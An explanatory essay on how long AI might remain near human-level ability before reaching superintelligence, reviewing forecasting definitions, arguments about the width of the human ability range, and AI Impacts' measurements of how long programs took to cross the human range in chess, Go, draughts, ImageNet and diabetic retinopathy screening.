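# How long AI stays near human level, and when its risks would arrive

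## What it means for AI to match people, and for the match to be brief

Human-AI parity means that artificial intelligence (AI) does a given kind of work about as well as people do. Machines passed parity long ago in arithmetic and chess but have not reached it in handling everyday objects. Most paid work lies somewhere between, and a long-standing question is how long AI will stay near human level in that work before going far beyond it. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave the classic argument that the transition from parity to superintelligence would be short. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Current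 estimates of the transition's length range from months to decades.

How long AI stays near human level affects the risk. A long period gives people time to find and fix faults in systems they can still check, but it also prolongs their exposure to whatever harm human-level AI can do. A short period ends that exposure sooner, but superintelligence then arrives before laws and safety research are ready for it.

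In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the spread in forecasts to differing definitions. They find that forecasts still vary a lot among people who share both definitions and data.

### Four kinds of parity

Parity is easiest to check on a single task, provided the claim specifies the task and the people. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the best models outscore "Ph.D-level experts" on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This is a real result but a much smaller one than "AI has matched scientists", because, according to a note in the paper, the experts include people still enrolled in a doctoral programme and the questions cover only biology, physics and chemistry.

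Scores also depend on how a test treats people and models. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording confuses her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format. Human participants also often get instructions and practice rounds that models do not.

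Tests can also overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark results from METR with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. Naam finds that AI manages far shorter tasks in the messy conditions of real work. From June to October 2026, the length of task it could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which had not released the same detail. So even for one kind of work, AI can match people on a test and on the job at different dates.

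AI can reach parity with humans in total research effort without any single system matching a human researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse put this parity at the point where AI adds as much to research output as doubling the number of human researchers would. Later in the same essay, under the heading "AI-human cognitive parity", they describe it as AI being collectively able to do almost all the cognitive work of research, which is a stricter standard because it requires breadth. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates the difference. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year, although its predictions leave out some of what experiments reveal. Enough narrow programs like this could in principle double the world's research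 output without any AI being able to replace a biologist.

AI systems can also match individual people before their combined output matches humanity's. Suppose AI developers could run a hundred thousand AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. The world has roughly ten million human researchers, so the AI contribution would start at about one percent of the human one. It would soon exceed that level if it grew 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from current trends.

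Most people use "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that matches people across all cognitive work. It matters a lot which people the AI is compared with. Google DeepMind has described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An AI could meet the looser definition for some time before it met the stricter one, so two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether parity had arrived.

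Physical work needs separate treatment, because an AI that matched every lawyer and programmer might still be unable to wire a house. It would depend on human workers until it became self-sufficient, meaning it had the robots, factories, mines and power to keep growing without human labour. Strength is less of an obstacle than skill. Picking up an unfamiliar object with five fingers takes perception and judgement, so a definition of "cognitive work" that excludes such skills leaves out a good deal of what human brains do.

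### Milestones on the way up

Forecasters have tried to replace "human level" with events that somebody could recognise. The most widely used set comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares using only AI with using only people, so a company could pass the point and still find that its engineers, working with the AI, were worth their salaries. The milestone falls within the period of parity in coding and doesn't show when that period ends.

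Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a hypothetical test for it. If the AI were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it would have to be able to fully automate 95 percent of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It would not have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips. The test covers only remote jobs, so it excludes physical work.

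The same group defines superintelligence relative to the spread of human ability. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI must exceed the best person by twice the gap between the best person and the median professional. If, for illustration, the best person alive is five standard deviations above the median professional, superintelligence begins at fifteen standard deviations above that median. No real population contains anyone at that level, so the definition relies on imagining people drawn from endless parallel Earths. It is doubtful that a bell curve means anything that far out, but the definition still sets the distance from the best human to superintelligence relative to a gap between humans.

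### Takeoff and diffusion

Takeoff is the rise in AI capability from about human level to superintelligence. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use "fast takeoff" more broadly, for anything under a year, which Bostrom would mostly have called moderate. They also measure from the Automated Coder, whereas Bostrom measured from a general human baseline. The same forecast may therefore be called "fast" in one text and "moderate" in another.

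Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into use across the economy, and it can happen without a takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of a tool that never set off runaway progress. Xerox released its first successful plain-paper copier, the 914, in 1959, and copiers spread to offices around the world. They sped up research slightly, including Xerox's own research into copiers. This was technically a feedback loop, but it died out almost at once.

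Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so any example of takeoff without diffusion is partly hypothetical. In one such example, a laboratory's AI goes from matching its own researchers to superintelligence in a year, on the laboratory's own computers, while hospitals and courts still use last year's software. The early part of such a takeoff may already be visible. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and call an acceleration of that size very unexpected. The acceleration is inside one company and does not depend on how many other firms have adopted its products.

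AI researchers make the same distinction in their forecasts. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Changing the wording while keeping the same definition shifts such answers by ten to fifteen years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap.

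### Why parity has no single date

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that intelligence lies on a single scale, as talk of AI "reaching" human level suggests. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, a creature can do well with some and very badly with others, and there is no neutral way to weight them. If someone scored a system's intelligence using a weighted list of task types, another equally sensible list would give a very different score. They describe AI as having "strange intelligence", meaning that it is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and that even within one domain it is capable of striking insight and of errors that few people would make.

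The argument against any single figure for general intelligence is strong. It is weaker against claims that AI matches people at a particular kind of work, because the purpose of the work determines how much each ability counts. An employer who wants to know whether AI can do the accounts does not need a theory of all possible environments. The test of 95 percent of remote jobs is useful even though it is arbitrary in the sense Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

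They go further and predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, which would make superintelligence in the full sense unlikely. That does not follow from uneven abilities alone, because even a system's weakest ability could exceed that of the best human. A chess engine, for example, can play some positions much better than others and still beat the world champion from all of them. Different architectures are a reason to expect uneven abilities, but how far the weakest ones will improve is a separate question.

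AI is still weak at some tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of such tasks on November 24, 2026, with 544 questions in text and images, about a fifth of them public. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that the researchers at Google could check whether a model that solves one also solves the others. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

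This result may not put models below human level, because the questions are not a fair sample of easy questions. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five leading models had already got wrong. The selection rule also required only that most people can do the tasks, not that they get them right every time, and a bored person working through 544 of them would make mistakes too. Google also reports in its launch note, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, that frontier models made significant progress over the previous six months. Still, occasional errors matter more than the single-try score suggests, because a model can match people on each step of a long job without matching them on the whole job. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time and twenty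 in a row only about 54 percent.

The same unevenness appears at the top of the scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted. Skills also do not arrive in the expected order. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, AI automated coding first and only later matched the top researchers in research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) cited preliminary results in which one model, Opus 5, matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, while its forecasts still placed the Automated Coder in the future. Matching human experts is a lower bar than matching the best researcher, so these results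 are compatible with the 2025 model, but the stages clearly overlap.

Parity is therefore an interval, which begins in each skill when AI passes a weak performer and ends when it passes the best person alive. The dates differ between skills. Within one skill, the interval may be very short. Across all skills, counting from the first in which AI passed the best person to the last in which it passes a weak performer, it has already lasted decades, because calculators are old and robot hands are still clumsy. Estimates of "decades" and "months" can both be right if they measure different things.

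A whole job usually needs many skills together, so AI cannot take it over until the weakest necessary skill is good enough. By then, its stronger skills may be far beyond any person's. The AI would go from a brilliant but unreliable assistant to something better than any employee, with little time in between at the level of an ordinary colleague. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people may be caught off guard if they expect a machine that acts just like them to appear before superintelligence.

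### Width divided by speed

For a single skill, or a fixed bundle of skills, the time AI spends near human level follows from a simple formula:

duration = width of the human range ÷ speed of progress

The human range is the span of performance from a beginner or weak performer to the best person alive. AI's crossing time is how long it takes to go from a stated point in that range to beyond the best person. The width of the range and the speed of AI progress have to be measured in the same unit. A convenient one is a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The following numbers are invented.

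| Skill | Width (tenfold steps) | Speed (steps per year) | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range, slow progress | 1 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Wide range, moderate progress | 6 | 1 | 6 years |
| Wide range, fast progress | 6 | 4 | 18 months |

In the last row, matching the best person takes a million times more effective compute than matching the beginner, yet AI crosses that range in less than half the time it needs for the narrow range in the first row.

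AI's speed need not stay constant. If AI covers one step in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, it crosses the six-step range in two years and nine months, instead of the six years it would take at one step a year. There is a particular reason to expect something like this in AI research, because as AI climbs through the human range there, it can help improve AI software, which improves AI further without any extra chips. Where this software feedback loop operates, AI's speed depends on how much of the range it has already covered.

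The formula also applies above the human range. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as twice as far above the best person as the best person is above the median professional. If AI took one year to go from the median professional to the best, it would need two more years to reach superintelligence at the same speed, or one more if the speed doubled. On this definition, a wide human range also puts superintelligence further away. But the great distance between a novice and a genius isn't enough to show that AI will stay near human level for decades. One also has to show that AI will cross that distance slowly.

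## Arguments that the span of human ability is narrow or wide

The best-known argument that the human range is narrow comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he argues that people usually rank minds on a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other people. He draws a longer line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee and continues far past Einstein. On that line, the village idiot and Einstein are so close together that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

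The essay supplies the first three premises below. A forecast about AI based on the essay also needs the other two.

1. All human brains have nearly the same design. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and perhaps a few small genetic differences.
2. The difference in design between any human brain and a chimpanzee's is much larger.
3. Minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible.
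4. Where two minds differ little in design, engineers need little work to get from one to the other.
5. Engineers do not slow down when their AI reaches the human level.

If all five hold, an AI that took decades to match the weakest people should overtake the best soon afterwards.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about minds above Einstein by arguing that human brains are badly suited to science. Evolution shaped them for hunting and for arguing over food, and a person with trillions of synapses still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006, and told him that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky thought Hofstadter was failing to imagine anything beyond people, though he admitted that his own imagination came from science fiction, which is not evidence.

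### Evidence from brains and evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses human evolution as evidence about how much work it takes to improve a mind. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a larger prefrontal cortex, but otherwise much the same gross anatomy. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, a short time for natural selection. A mutation with a fitness advantage *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. For an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations.

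About 340 such mutations could therefore spread one after another in 300,000 generations. Unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, but one that helps only in the presence of another has to wait until the other is common. So evolution had little time to build new machinery that required many mutations in sequence, and whatever separates people from chimpanzees is probably a fairly short series of improvements to a brain that already worked.

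Yudkowsky also sees no sign that the later improvements were harder than the earlier ones. In the fossil record, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. He calls human intelligence the icing on a chimpanzee cake. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

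This evidence concerns the step from apes to people, but a forecast about the human range also needs evidence about differences between people. Brain size explains little of those differences. It correlates with IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may account for some of that. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was nowhere near twice the average size, yet his scientific output was far more than twice the average. Yudkowsky infers that factors other than size can greatly affect output. He also rules out the crudest version of the brain-size argument, that 25 percent more brain would be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that much larger than average.

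Einstein is the usual example of a small difference in brains having a large effect. In 1905 he proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable even without intelligence needing to improve intelligence* argues that he was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, and that his brain had not needed three times as much training as theirs. An AI near his level might therefore become much more capable after a small change.

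Several readers of that essay disagreed. One pointed out that discoveries go to whoever is ahead, so a physicist with a slight lead can make most of them. In that case Einstein's record shows that an AI slightly better than the best scientist could have very large effects, but not how long developers would take to build one. Another reader suggested that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so small adjustments could still bring large gains. Developers already tune AI for abstract reasoning, so they may have used up the equivalent gains before AI reaches Einstein's level.

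### A broken rocket car

A more basic objection challenges the premise that little engineering work separates similar designs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, accepts that human brains are very similar, but argues that the smartest people may just have better copies of the same design. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair, whereas getting from the first car to a rocket car could take two centuries. An engineer building a first car would therefore be wrong to infer from the rocket cars' similarity that once the new car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

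Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's. AI passed the level of dead people long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living people.

The biological counterpart of the fuel tank is the balance between harmful mutations, which keep appearing, and natural selection, which keeps removing them. This balance may produce much of the variation in human intelligence. If so, people would differ a lot whether improving the design was easy or hard, and engineers couldn't use the variation to work out which it was. Grace allows an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of designing a small improvement, but there is no obvious reason why it should.

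I think her objection defeats the inference from similar brains to a quick crossing, at least without further evidence.

 

The argument from damage does not undermine the evolutionary evidence, because damage does not explain the difference between chimpanzees and humans. It even gives one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly. If most people are damaged copies of a good design, engineers who built that design without the damage would land near the top of the range at once. The speed of the crossing therefore depends a lot on whether developers are reproducing the brain's design or gradually improving a different one.

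Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, also estimates how much doubling brain size would raise intelligence, taking the correlation between the two at face value. She puts the standard deviation of brain size at about 10 percent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. With a correlation of one third, a doubled brain would be about two standard deviations more intelligent. She equates this with roughly 300 points on the Elo scale for rating chess players, whereas chess programs gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware. On these numbers, an AI that worked like a brain might cross the human range much faster than chess programs did. Grace calls the correlations problematic but suggestive. The calculation extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond existing brain sizes.

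### Why the range might be wide

The blogger Scott Alexander changed his mind about the argument. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), he used an invented scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200, and warned of a possible fast takeoff. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), he weighed the argument against Grace's finding that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. He found both convincing and looked for a way to reconcile them.

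Harmful mutations could explain why people vary, but Alexander thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He then considered whether people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. A child whose powerful computer runs only *Minecraft* can build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it will be very slow. Chess beginners may be using their brains in a similarly indirect way, while masters have learned to use the brain's full power more directly. Driving is a problem for this explanation because it draws on the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars still seemed to Alexander to have been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

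Another possibility was that AI is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. This is surely partly true, but Alexander could not see why the average would so often fall within the human range.

That left the possibility that Hofstadter was right and the range is very wide. Suppose mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached chimpanzee level in five years would, at the same speed, need another 45 to reach Einstein. Alexander could not rule this out, and one of his measurements shows why the question is hard to settle. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee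 to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Brain measurements can't establish which comparison to use, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would deny that any single scale is the right one.

Alexander also gave a reason AI might cross even a very wide range quickly. If evolution increased intelligence so much in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

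### The argument over language models

Language models were the first broad test of these arguments, because they do many kinds of work and have spent years within the human range. In 2025 a social media user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He added that crossing it had so far taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

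A critic who had once worked at MIRI welcomed this as an overdue admission. Another participant objected that the 2008 essay was about how large the differences between minds can be, and that chatbots had provided no evidence against that. The critic conceded the point. Yudkowsky then wrote that the critic had understood him correctly the first time, and that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. The objection is right about the essay, which makes no claim about speed, but it does not address what Yudkowsky had expected about speed.

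In a 2008 book chapter, he imagined AI slowly passing mice and chimpanzees, then crossing the human range in about a month. He called that exact scenario implausible, mostly because he expected self-improvement to make progress less steady. In his debates from that period, a "fast" rise in capability meant weeks or hours. Language models have clearly taken longer than that. But if AI started from the bottom of the range in 2024, it took about two more years to reach the extremely hard problems that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve, which is much longer than a month but far shorter than 75 years.

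Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that language models are the wrong kind of AI to test his forecast. They say the models make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge, and since extra knowledge raises performance slowly, they move through the human range slowly too. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a footnote to his 2013 paper. If AI did get stuck between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, he wrote, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* by some method that did not carry over to human abilities, as they had in chess. The defence therefore predates the evidence it is used to explain. But it makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can claim that an AI that stays near human level was built the wrong way.

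### Thirty person-years to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made the most specific recent version of this argument in 2025. He expects superintelligence to come from a design that learns as the human brain does, rather than from language models. He guesses that getting from that design's first impressive results to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Three hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly.

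Byrnes believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, mainly in the brain's cortex. Billions of people with basically one brain design have learned everything from farming to industrial design, so he expects one AI design to learn all of it too, without engineers having to develop each skill separately. He also thinks a system that does not imitate people has to make most of its progress before it becomes useful at all. If researchers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

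Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a simple core can still take years to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers needed many years to get from the early versions to the current ones. He expects a brain-like design to develop the same way. Its early versions might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain to match top experts, and developers would have to remove that inefficiency step by step. They would also combine the new design with language models as soon as it helped, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Greenblatt still expects a fairly short takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

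Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about what Go shows. Byrnes compares his future design to AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and says it needed a lot of work to match a skilled player but very little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt estimates that in Go a tenfold increase in computing was worth two to four standard deviations of human skill. At that rate, going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5 would take about 30 to 300 times more computing. For AI that is matching top humans in practice, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would require nearly 40,000 times more. Grace's brain-size calculation implies that a brain about seven times larger would be enough. These figures are only loosely comparable, since brain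 size and training computation are different things, but they show how little agreement there is about the width of the human range.

Another objection to Byrnes is that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful innovations, perhaps twenty. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was expensive, or no better than an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. Byrnes answers that a partial version would not count as impressive, because language models could already do everything it did. This is a fair reply, but it makes his interval depend on how good language models are. The better they become, the later a new design will first seem impressive, and the shorter the remaining distance to superintelligence will look. The new design would also arrive in a world where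 AI already did much of people's work.

### Does human text hold models back?

Byrnes's view depends partly on the idea that language models stay near human level because they learn from people. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of human text, which takes it from knowing nothing to roughly human performance within months. Going further is harder because the internet contains plenty of ordinary writing but very little by people at Einstein's level. If this is right, models have spent years in the human range because of how they are trained, and those years are weak evidence of how wide the range is.

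One would then expect progress to slow once models had absorbed most of what people write. Greenblatt sees no such slowdown. The length of task AI can complete kept growing smoothly after the period when developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining, and if anything grew faster. Other participants replied that the comparison should be with a single training run, in which a model goes from nothing to human level in months, while each advance beyond that requires new research. Both descriptions fit the same history, because Greenblatt's concerns progress across generations of models and the other concerns progress within a single run.

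Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its attempts work, so the model can improve on every human example it has seen. Late in 2024 the best language models could barely reason, according to one participant in the 2025 debate, and eight months later two systems built on language models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Go offers a closer comparison, because the first version of AlphaGo began by imitating human games and later versions did not. Greenblatt guesses that the first version gained less from each increase in computing as it passed through the human range. If so, imitation slows progress through that range, although even the self-taught programs needed far more computing to go from skilled to superhuman.

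Imitation cannot be the whole explanation for long crossings of the human range, because chess programs spent decades in that range without learning from human text. A brain-like AI might also slow down near human level if, like people, it learned much of what it knew from other people. Once it caught up with its human teachers, it would have to discover everything else for itself.

### Which premises data can test

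Researchers can already test whether progress slows in the human range by measuring how long AI took to go from the level of weak human performers to that of the best in different kinds of work. They can also test the effect of imitation by training similar systems with and without human examples and comparing how much computing power each needs to cross the same range. Geneticists may eventually establish how much of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations. If most of it does, Grace's objection becomes much stronger.

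Machines already outperform the best people at some kinds of work, such as chess. Measurements of brains cannot show how far it is possible to surpass the best people across all cognitive work. Data also cannot settle whether the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is "tiny", because the answer depends on whether one measures it by genes, brain volume, achievements or computing.

Byrnes's most important premise is also the hardest to check, because it concerns how much work it would take to improve a design that nobody has built. Past crossings of the human range by chess programs and language models are some evidence, but he can reply that those systems worked differently. Researchers will be able to count the person-years of work only after the new design produces its first impressive results, and if he is right, they will then have very little time to act on what they learn.

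## How long AI has taken to cross the human range in measured tasks

Chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best human player. Image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Both figures come from AI Impacts, which has published a series of short studies of these crossings, most of them in October 2020.

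For each task, the researchers choose a measure that applies to both people and programs, identify the levels of a beginner and of the best human performer, and look for the first year a program passed each level. The year for the beginner level is usually harder to find, because few people recorded how badly early programs did.

### Games

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that AI took 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from a beginner's rating to one above the human record. It uses Elo ratings, on which a beginner has about 800 points and an average player about 1500. The highest human rating in the study is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. The start date comes from an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which puts a program at about 800 in 1957. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 by about 1950, but AI Impacts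 preferred the later date, partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, when the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

AI Impacts does not count the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, because the weaker side can win a short match. Counting it would cut the crossing to 40 years.

The ratings also show no sign that progress in chess slowed once programs had matched people, which fits one of the premises behind Yudkowsky's forecast. The best program gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. This is a rough check, because ratings from different lists are only loosely comparable. The crossing took so long because programs had to gain 2,100 points at about 43 a year.

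AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years for draughts, on weaker evidence. The period runs from 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his draughts program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title by default, so 1994 is the year a program matched, or nearly matched, the best player. In 2007, a team of computer scientists worked out how either side can always force a draw.

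Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years. Programs played better than beginners by 1987, and perhaps long before. The period ends in May 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Because three games are weak evidence, Grace adds that a version from October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. The October version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 360 points weaker than he was.

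StarCraft is a war game in which both players move at once and cannot see everything the other is doing. Korzekwa (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 21 years, from the game's release in 1998 to the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over a strong professional in 2018. Both dates are uncertain. The first assumes that somebody could have written a program able to beat a new player in 1998, which is based on private conversations with people who write such programs. The professional in the 2018 match seems to have ranked 13th on that year's circuit, so the win did not establish that AlphaStar could beat the best players. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, released in 2010, so the crossing in that game took at most about eight years.

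*AI Performance on Human Tasks* applies the same method to limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bets. The program Loki played better than the average person in 1997, and in 2015 the program Cepheus played so well that no opponent could expect to profit against it. These results are 18 years apart, although Polaris, developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals.

### Photographs and eye scans

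In the ImageNet test, a program names five categories for a photograph and is marked correct if the right one is among them. There were no records of how human beginners perform, so for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers asked a few friends to take the test. Five people scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. The upper mark was 94.9 percent, scored by the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images and learned many of the categories. A program called AlexNet passed the beginners' median in 2012 with 84.7 percent, and a Microsoft program passed the upper mark in 2015 with 95.5 percent.

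Those three years followed at least 14 years of work below the human range. That figure also depends on which people set the range. The best of the five untrained people did better than AlexNet, and nobody has trained for ImageNet from childhood as grandmasters do for chess, so the best human error rate may be well below 5.1 percent. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses different thresholds, including defining superhuman as half the human error rate, and gets four years. About eight years after the Microsoft result, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people were still better than the models at recognising objects in real applications.

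Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with ophthalmologists on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes they detect) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes they correctly identify as healthy).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
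|---|---|---|
| Average ophthalmologist | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The 1996 program already caught more disease than the doctors, but it raised over three times as many false alarms. Programs from the years between mostly did better on one of these measures by doing worse on the other. Johnson's summary puts the crossing at about ten years, but the two dates are twenty years apart.

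Even that end point did not hold everywhere. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The systems caught between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

### Where the clock starts

In chess, most of the 49 years passed before programs could challenge strong players. In 1988 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Bent Larsen, the first time a program had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament. Deep Blue beat the world champion nine years later. The last stage was much shorter in Go. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, in March 2016. Crossing the human range in Go took five months if counted from the win over Fan Hui, but more than thirty years if counted from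 beginner level.

AI did not far surpass people at chess, draughts or Go soon after reaching a beginner's level. This contradicts the claim, made by some people who expect a fast takeoff, that AI far surpasses people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. They can reply that a beginner's level is often useless. For an employer who can tolerate at most 10 percent errors, AI went from useless in 2012, when AlexNet made too many errors, to preferable by 2015, when a program was faster and more accurate than a trained person and did not get tired.

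Measuring from the professional standard helps predict when people will lose their jobs to AI, while measuring from the beginner's level helps estimate warning time, because observers can see that a task is within reach once a program plays like a beginner. A high starting point doesn't guarantee a quick finish, since the retinopathy programs began close to the experts and still needed twenty years.

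### Teams of people and machines

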